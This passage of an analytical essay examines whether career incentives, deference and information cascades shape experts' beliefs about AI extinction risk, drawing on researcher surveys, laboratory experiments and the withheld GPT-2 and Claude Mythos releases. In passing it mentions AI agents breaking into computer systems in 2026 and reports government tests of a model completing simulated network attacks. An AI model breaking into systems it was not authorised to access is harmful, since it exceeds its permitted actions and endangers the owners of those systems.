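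Spending records also miss some of the most influential claims, because prominent people can reach millions without paying for advertisements. After Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Trump dismissed such concerns as "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called them a "distraction". A slowdown would have reduced Nvidia's chip sales. Huang also said that if laboratories couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", although Nvidia would then have lost some of its largest customers.

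## Surveys of expert belief and deference

Executives and campaigners make their claims about AI in public, where customers, voters and regulators can react to them. Researchers' survey answers, by contrast, usually reach the public only as part of an average, so a researcher can't get a television invitation by giving an alarming answer or please an employer by giving a reassuring one. If people exaggerate or hide their fears for gain, their survey answers should differ from their public statements. Surveys also reach many researchers who hold no shares in an AI company and have never given an interview.

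### Four rounds of one survey

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 researchers and 2,052 replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses.

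The team asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The table compares the four editions. The 2016 median comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

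| Edition | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year with an even chance of machines beating humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 47 percent of those who answered the general question in 2023 had already given at least 10 percent. Since the median that year was 5 percent, almost nobody can have answered between 5 and 10, so a small shift in answers was enough to move the median to 10. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from the 16.2 percent that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence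 at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives for 2023.

The older results are some evidence against the view that money and attention created researchers' fears. In 2016 Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI had nothing to sell. By the autumn of 2023 both were raising billions, and warnings of extinction were front-page news. Yet the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Grace's team had widened the pool from two conferences to six publication venues by 2023, but researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Most of those surveyed had little prospect of sharing in the new rewards, so the results are weaker evidence about the few who did.

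The surveys also leave people room to choose between true findings. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2098. The two milestones sound almost identical, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. A writer can quote the task forecast to sound urgent or the occupation forecast to sound calm. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* takes the calmer option, reporting that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

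The latest answers, from December 2024, predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. In that survey, 34 percent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to measure a change, and a real shift could have come from the break-ins, the publicity around Coxon's resignation, or both.

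### The case against the AI Impacts survey

When AI Impacts released its 2023 survey results, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI would be capable of. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything.

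Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that it attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, whose backers had also supported campaigns about existential risk.

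Grace responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, conceding much of van Erven's point. She agreed that it is unclear what catastrophe respondents had in mind, that some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and that a headline mentioning only extinction can mislead. Dietterich's objection applies to only some of the questions. The general extinction question does not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and its median answer in 2023 was 5 percent, the same as for the question that does.

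Grace has better evidence on who chose to answer. The team described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents about $50 regardless of their answers. Of those who answered any question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes. People who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the danger.

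People like Dietterich, who refuse because they disagree with the premise, are harder to account for. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If a tenth of non-respondents had been sceptics who would all have answered less than 5 percent, and the rest had resembled the respondents, the share of all invited researchers at 5 percent or more would have been about 53 percent. If a sixth had been such sceptics, it would have been just under half. Only 12 people told AI Impacts why they had declined the 2024 survey, and two of them, a sixth, gave reasons of this kind. Grace says this tiny poll could point to about a tenth of non-respondents, but she considers that unlikely and thinks such people are probably few. It seems safe to conclude that a large share of researchers take the possibility seriously, but the exact median depends on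 how non-respondents would have answered.

Another problem is that respondents who write "5 percent" may not mean it. In one experiment, researchers showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace replies that somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Both points are fair, but an effect that large is a good reason not to treat the survey's percentages as careful calculations.

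Grace's defence on funding is weaker. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while secretly adding some. This answers a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the possibility that funders who worry about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it, which could happen without any pressure on Grace. Readers can at least check her work, because the data are public and others have reanalysed them.

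### What a different question finds

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, most of them from people at universities. Only about 3 percent of the answers named existential risk, and another 4 percent named problems of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

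The two surveys took place within six months of each other, and people can cite one to claim that half of AI researchers fear extinction and the other to claim that hardly any do. Both results can be accurate, because a researcher may think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. AI Impacts' respondents showed the same priorities when asked about several dangers. In 2024, 83 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought so about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

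Each team also chose a question that suited its interests. AI Impacts studies the long-term future and asked for a probability of extinction, a question that will always produce a number. O'Donovan and colleagues want the public to have more say over AI and criticise the attention paid to speculative risks. They let respondents name only one worry, which keeps unlikely risks out of the results.

Grace considers her method stronger and puts the London survey's response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for her 2023 edition. However, the 4 percent includes only the responses the London team analysed, while the 15 percent includes everyone who answered any question. The London rate was 7.6 percent if everyone who started the survey is included. The London team also did not pay participants and reported less about who did not respond, so Grace's survey still looks like the better guide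 to opinion across the field, though by a smaller margin than she suggests.

### Employers, seniority and time spent on the subject

If careers shape beliefs about AI risk, survey answers should vary with who employs the respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent at universities), and almost none named damage to the environment. These answers could reflect an incentive to play down harms that an employer might have to answer for, or people who think AI is mostly harmless may be happier to work for companies. The findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that industry researchers in general exaggerate the danger to sell products.

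AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5 percent among both industry and academic researchers. But its sample probably includes few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish fewer papers at the conferences it draws on. Those employees have the most money at stake, and most of the argument about incentives concerns them.

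Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Samuel Marks's remark that Anthropic's senior staff are the most concerned therefore doesn't describe the field as a whole. If he is right about Anthropic, the cause is probably particular to the company.

Time spent thinking about the subject made surprisingly little difference. Grace's team asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it a little or very little gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Grace correctly uses this to show that committed worriers did not drive the result. But it also raises doubt about how informative the result is, because someone who can't remember ever considering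 the question has no evidence of her own to report. Her 5 percent may mean "unlikely but not impossible", or may be a number she picked up from the news.

The gap is much larger between AI researchers and people who work on existential risk professionally. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Grace and colleagues, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among forecasters with excellent records on other questions, 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among general specialists in existential risk, of whom there were only 15. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, though that figure may include causes other than AI.

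Risk estimates also differ between employers within that community. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, had predicted that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, would give much higher estimates than anyone else, and they did. Career incentives would explain this pattern, but so would the simpler possibility that people who are terrified of AI apply to work at an institute devoted to stopping it. The institute's views were already well known, which allowed the commenter to predict the answers and also makes the institute easy for like-minded people to find.

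The same survey prompted a rough comparison of private and public estimates. Anonymous answers should be more alarming than signed ones if people hid their fears in public to look respectable, and less alarming if they exaggerated. According to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, neither pattern holds consistently. The survey's anonymous estimates were higher than most earlier estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower ones. These estimates came from different people answering somewhat different questions, so a proper test would need private and public estimates from the same people.

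### Whom people follow on timelines

Few surveys ask respondents where they got their opinions, but *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) did. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular with people who work on AI risk named, in order, the three people they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

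In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suspected that everyone's opinions came from about ten people. The survey answers were more varied than Clarke expected, and more people claimed to have views of their own. But anyone could take part, and people with independent views may have been keener to respond because having such views is considered cool on these forums. This small social reward for appearing independent would make deference look rarer than it is. Some of the less famous people listed may also have been deferring to the more famous ones.

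Even honest respondents may not know how much they defer. One forum user admitted that Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years had strongly influenced views that felt independent. The user would have given both forecasts less weight if encountering them for the first time.

Cotra's popularity has at least two explanations. She had published the most detailed public model of AI timelines, which is a good reason to follow her. She also worked for the field's largest funder, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to take her dates seriously whatever their quality. Clarke's survey can't separate these explanations, but Cotra's change of mind could have helped show whether people were deferring to her. By 2022 she had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. If her followers were deferring to her, their dates should have moved soon afterwards, while those of people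 who followed Kokotajlo or nobody should have stayed the same.

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people in the effective altruism movement should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more weight than those of other established researchers. Yudkowsky had thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone, but he had also made dramatic predictions before, including one in his youth that nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel added that the first people to see a danger may be attached to their theory, or may have seen it first because they needed less evidence than others.

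Garfinkel's evidence that people deferred was the response to an essay Yudkowsky had published that April, which treated human extinction as almost certain. Garfinkel said the essay caused a great stir despite containing no significant new arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having that effect if someone else had written it. This suggests deference, but an extreme statement by a famous person also gets attention from people who think it is wrong.

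Critics objected that Garfinkel had looked for embarrassing examples, as he admitted, and that one could probably assemble a similar list for any thinker who had made bold claims. One critic argued that judging people this way rewards those who say little or repeat the average opinion, and that if everyone then defers to them, people end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. The same critic argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky's record there was excellent. Garfinkel replied that originality and accuracy are different talents. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of disaster was 5 percent or 99 percent.

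The critic thought the best evidence for Yudkowsky was that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. That would be good evidence if its members had examined the arguments independently, but if they had moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, they would only be repeating his opinion.

### Too much disagreement for one cascade

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, whereas an information cascade should leave people giving much the same answer. In 2023 the middle 90 percent of their estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome ran from 0 to 70 percent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at between 60 and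 80 percent. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

Specialists in AI safety disagree with one another as well. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 series of forum posts, reports interviews with 17 of them about how AI might go wrong, what would help and what mistakes their movement had made. They didn't agree on the mistakes. Some thought the movement had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, and others thought it was wrong to campaign for a pause. Common complaints included insularity and a lack of independent thought, so some insiders saw copying one another's views as a problem.

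In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. He warns that they may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Survey respondents who consult a chatbot before answering could help to create that consensus.

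Wide disagreement rules out a single cascade across the whole field, but there could still be several smaller cascades with different leaders, which would leave few independent opinions. The three Swedish professors may have formed their views separately or influenced each other. Guessing also produces wide disagreement, and many of AI Impacts' respondents had hardly considered the question.

It helps to record experts' opinions before they hear from one another. In a Delphi study, the organisers ask experts the same questions in several rounds, normally showing them the group's earlier answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued, such as over a million deaths or $100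 billion in losses. Their final answers can't be counted as 272 independent judgments, because the method encourages people to reconsider in the light of what others think. Comparing each expert's first and last answers would show how far they moved towards the group, and asking them why they moved would help to separate the influence of good arguments from the wish to fit in.

Studying how careers affect belief requires a similar comparison over years. A researcher can answer an anonymous survey sincerely even if a decade of praise, grants or share options has shaped her opinion, and a single survey can't detect this. AI Impacts has contacted some of the same researchers more than once. With their permission, it could link their answers and compare those who left a university for an AI company between surveys with similar colleagues who stayed. If the estimates of those who left changed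 more, the new job would be a likely cause, whether through its pay, its culture or what they learned there. If their views already differed before they left, the companies were attracting or choosing people who thought that way.

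## Controlled experiments on copying, headlines and warnings

A researcher who becomes more worried after joining an AI safety institute might have changed her mind because of her salary, her colleagues or what she learned there. An experiment can separate these causes by assigning the reward at random. Randomly assigning AI researchers to employers would be hard, so most of the relevant experiments use other subjects, such as a traffic accident, jars of coins or pop songs. They can show that a mechanism exists, but not how much of the public argument about AI it explains.

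### Giving people a stake in the answer

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. They randomly assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant within each pair and had the students negotiate a settlement for small sums of real money. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000.

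Half of the pairs learned which side they were on before they opened the file. In those pairs, the plaintiff's guess of the judge's award was on average about $18,600 higher than the defendant's. The other pairs learned their sides only after reading, and their gap was about $6,900. Learning their sides early also made pairs less likely to settle, with 28 percent failing to reach agreement, compared with 6 percent of the others. In the team's first study of the same lawsuit, published in 1993, the settlement that plaintiffs considered fair was about $17,700 higher than the one defendants did. Students could not be paid for accuracy on that question, because fairness has no correct answer to check against, but the bias in their guesses about the judge persisted even with a bonus for accuracy.

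The students had nothing to gain by exaggerating a private guess, and they lost money if it was wrong. The gap between the two sides' guesses is therefore good evidence of sincere but motivated belief, which is hard to observe outside a laboratory. It gives no reason to expect the bias to favour alarm over reassurance, because it doesn't show which side moved further.

Someone who studied the arguments about superintelligence before she had a job or shares at stake is like a student who read the file before learning her side, so this bias should have affected her original view less. That counts in favour of people such as Amodei, who was already worried in 2013. But since founding their companies, such people have read everything new with their side already chosen. The size of the bias among AI researchers is also hard to estimate from these experiments, because a career is a much bigger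 stake than a few dollars, but a researcher has years to notice her mistakes and critics who will point them out.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reduced the bias by telling students about it and asking them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. AI companies and campaign groups could try this with little effort, although colleagues on the same side might list only objections they can easily answer.

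The lawsuit experiment measured private judgments, while *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how rewards affect advice. About 150 people played a guessing game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Cain and colleagues told only some of the estimators about the second arrangement.

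| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, and the estimator did not know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, and the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Paying advisers for high estimates raised their advice by almost $4, and disclosing the payment raised it by another $4. Estimators who knew about the payment went about $6 below the advice on average, compared with about $3.35 for those who didn't know. But this extra discount was smaller than the $4 increase in the advice, so the estimators who knew still ended up with higher estimates.

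*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons advisers might behave worse after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects listeners to discount what she says. She may also feel that she has done her duty by admitting the conflict and is now free to act on it.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Sincere but biased advisers are more common outside the laboratory, and listeners find them harder to discount. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the coin-jar advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and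 may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

Reputation restrains a coin-jar adviser because somebody eventually counts the coins, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction.

Disclosure is also less useful for AI because the direction of the bias can be unclear. In the jar experiment, estimators who knew about the payment also knew which way it pushed the advice. A reader who learns that an Anthropic engineer owns shares can't tell whether to adjust the engineer's estimate of the danger up or down, because nobody has established whether alarm raises the share price. Disclosures like those that Navaie and Ng recommend would help more where the direction is obvious, as when the head of a chip company says that a slowdown is unnecessary.

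### Letting people see what others chose

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested information cascades in the laboratory, using evidence that was right two times in three, as in the earlier example. One urn held two light balls and one dark one, and the other held two dark balls and one light one. Anderson and Holt picked an urn at random. Six students took turns looking privately at one ball from it and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each student heard the earlier guesses but never saw the earlier balls, and a correct guess earned the student $2.

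Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the balls drawn made one possible. In the other 15, someone broke the pattern, usually by relying on their own ball even though the earlier guesses outweighed it. In later experiments with up to 40 people guessing in turn, cascades broke and re-formed repeatedly, which fits the theoretical claim that they are fragile.

People who copy others may not be reasoning as the theory assumes. In *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) repeated the experiment with 227 people and found that fewer than 10 percent could make the deductions it requires. Someone who just follows the majority often makes the same choice as someone who calculates the odds, so a cascade in the laboratory doesn't show that the copying was sensible.

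Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, varied the reward but not the evidence. When they paid people for agreeing with the majority, whether or not it was right, they saw substantial cascades. In another version, everyone earned money if the majority was right, which gave each person a reason to reveal her own evidence to those who came later. People then relied on their own evidence more often. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing incentives and copying together. It suggests that staff will share less of what they know in a workplace that rewards agreement, and that an institution can reduce copying by rewarding the group for being right.

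Unlike participants in the urn experiment, AI researchers can explain their reasons, wait for more evidence or refuse to answer, and they don't know how reliable other people's evidence is. Signing an open letter is closer to the experiment. Researchers could test for copying by showing AI experts the same new evidence about a model, randomly varying whose verdict they see first, and checking whether their final verdicts differ.

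Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how copying affects popularity. They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could repeat the same process eight times, which nobody can do with a public debate.

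The most popular songs had a larger share of downloads in the worlds with visible counts, and which songs were most popular varied from world to world. One song ranked 26th out of 48 among people who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Both the concentration of downloads and the variation between worlds grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

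In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity rankings partway through a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. An AI company or campaign group that bought fake shares for a post might therefore gain real ones, though a weak message would probably not stay popular forever.

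Warnings about AI also compete on websites that display counts and promote what is already popular, so two equally good warnings could easily have very different audiences. But people download songs they enjoy, whereas many people share a warning to argue with it. The music experiment also measured what people chose, not what they believed. The best evidence on belief comes from psychologists, who have found since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true after hearing it several times. That supports the simplest part of an availability cascade. However, most of the statements were trivia, on which people had no firm opinion and no stake.

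### Rewording the same headline

Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy, a website known for its click-bait, tested several headlines for each story by showing visitors one at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with records of 22,743 of these trials and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story. People had seen these headlines 205 million times and clicked on them almost 2.8 million times. The researchers used software to count the positive and negative words in the headlines.

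For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1 percent. These changes are relative to a low base, since people clicked on only 1.39 percent of the headlines they saw. A headline shown a million times would get about 13,900 clicks, and one more negative word would add about 320. An editor would notice this effect over thousands of stories, but it is much weaker than the phrase "fear sells" suggests.

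Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but a typical increase in the share of these words in a headline lowered the odds of a click by 0.7 percent. Sad words raised the odds by the same amount, and angry words made no clear difference. If readers of AI news behave in the same way, a headline about a chatbot's "awful" mistake might get more clicks than one about a "terrifying" future.

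Fear may matter more when people decide what to share than when they decide what to click. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public and affects a person's reputation, and earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people were nearly twice as likely to share links to negative articles. But the articles' tone was not randomly assigned, so people may have shared the negative ones more because they reported more important news.

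Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the Upworthy records, reported that 22 percent of the trials might not have been properly random, which put these results in doubt. The likely cause was a storage system that showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect trials and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks, but it used the same records, so it is only partly an independent confirmation.

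The trials compared ways of describing the same story, so they provide little evidence about which stories editors should choose. No headline trial can confirm or refute Steve Rose's comparison of worst-case and best-case AI scenarios, because those were two different articles. Upworthy's readers had also chosen a site that promised uplifting news, and its headlines became less effective as the novelty wore off. News sites that test their headlines today could settle the question for AI by publishing results for their AI stories, including the rejected headlines.

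### Warning people about a product

Critics who call AI warnings a form of advertising assume that telling people a product is dangerous can make them want it. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested a version of this idea in 1996. They asked students how much they wanted to watch violent programmes and films, and randomly varied whether the descriptions carried a warning label. The labels increased interest, particularly when the warning came from an authority. This is called the "forbidden fruit" effect, and the opposite effect, in which a warning puts people off, is called "tainted fruit".

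Whether a warning attracts or deters people depends on the audience. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt, 2012) cites a 2003 review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which found that high age ratings and content warnings attracted children aged 8 to 17 but could put off younger ones. The label experiments show that a warning can attract people, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic's warnings attract customers, because none of the participants were choosing a supplier. A hospital that buys an AI system risks its patients' records, while a teenager who watches a violent film risks a bad night's sleep. Part of the film's attraction is also that somebody is trying to stop the teenager from watching it, whereas the company warning the hospital wants to sell it the system.

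Experiments on claims about AI have mostly tested how warnings affect people's worries, including whether talk of extinction distracts them from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

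That is direct evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary readers, at least after they have looked briefly at some headlines. It doesn't cover settings where attention is limited by design. A parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss faulty facial recognition, however worried its members are about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. The evidence also doesn't rule out that a company could intend to distract people and fail.

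In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public support, and that warnings about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise concern more. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have reason to look for the most effective message and less reason to favour a particular one.

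If they are right, a campaign group that cared only about public support would talk about jobs. Groups that keep talking about extinction may do so because they believe it is the real danger, or because their donors do. Either reason would weaken the idea that they chose the message for its popularity, although following donors' beliefs would still be a response to incentives.

The nearest evidence on trust comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), which studied notices that warned people about AI's risks while they used a chatbot. After a period with the notices, people believed that fewer of the chatbot's answers were correct than they had before, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Written replies suggested that users checked individual answers more carefully without revising their general opinion of the technology. A company might therefore be able to warn its customers without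 much harm to its reputation. But everybody in the comparison saw the notices, and the two questions about correctness covered different periods, so something else may have caused the change. The notices were also about everyday use, and a chief executive's prediction of disaster could affect people quite differently.

### From these experiments to AI risk

The strongest causal evidence is for the first step, in which having a stake in a claim affects how people judge it. People who had been assigned a side believed what suited it, even in private and at some cost. People paid for high estimates gave high estimates. There is also strong evidence that people copy choices they can see, and that this makes popularity partly a matter of luck. There is weaker evidence that editors gain from negative headlines, since negative words bring only slightly more clicks and frightening words may bring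 fewer.

These experiments don't show that grants, salaries or shares have changed what AI researchers say, or that the order in which famous people spoke changed what their colleagues believe. Those claims are still inferences from experiments on students and music fans. Only the effect of AI warnings on public worry has been tested directly in a large randomised experiment, and the result went against a popular accusation.

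The claim that warnings attract investors has the least support relative to how often people make it. An experiment to test it would need to measure how a company's warning affects trust in the company, belief in its product's power and willingness to invest. Researchers may not have run one yet, but it would not be difficult. They could show each participant one of four articles at random, then give them $100 to divide between Anthropic shares and a fund that holds the whole market. The first article would describe the company without mentioning danger. The second would add a warning of extinction from its chief executive, the third would give the same warning from a professor with no stake in the company, and the fourth would report that one of the company's models had broken into an outside system.

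Suppose participants put $40 into Anthropic after the neutral article and $46 after the chief executive's warning. If they also put in $46 after the professor's warning, the idea of powerful AI would have attracted the extra money, and the company would gain nothing by delivering the message itself. If they put in only $40 after the professor's warning, the result would support the critics who call the company's warnings a sales pitch. The researchers should also ask participants how powerful and how trustworthy they think the company is, because a warning could raise one and lower the other, leaving the investment unchanged. Most participants would already have heard Anthropic's warnings, so the measured effect would be smaller than for someone hearing them for the first time.

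## Cases of similar warnings that spread differently

In May 2024 and again in September 2026, a researcher left a leading AI company and wrote on X that the industry was neglecting safety. The second post got more than 16 times as many views as the first. Such cases are the closest thing public debate has to an experiment, because the message stays roughly the same while the speaker, the evidence or the audience changes. But two or three of those usually change at once, so most comparisons are more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one.

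### Two models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not release the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Wired's headline left out that doubt and called the generator "too dangerous". OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy.

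OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing on sale, so holding GPT-2 back cost it no revenue. But it needed investors. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Parmy Olson, the columnist who made the marketing case in The Straits Times, says nothing happened after the full release except more curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

That is mostly right about GPT-2, whose text often drifted into nonsense. People have since used much better generators for spam and fake news, so OpenAI described a real danger but attributed it to the wrong model. Either deliberate exaggeration or honest caution about a new technology would have produced this outcome.

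Anthropic made a similar announcement on 7 April 2026, saying that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and that only selected organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these included Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other launch partners, plus more than 40 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

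Restricting the model meant giving up sales to everybody else, which OpenAI did not have to do in 2019. But the $100 million of free use was valued at Anthropic's own prices, so it cost the company less than that, and it let some of the world's largest companies try the product. Olson also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. She admitted that without access to the model, it was hard to judge how far the company was scaremongering.

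Britain's AI Security Institute did have access to Mythos, and it could compare the model with earlier systems because it had given AI models the same kinds of hacking test since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Mythos finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

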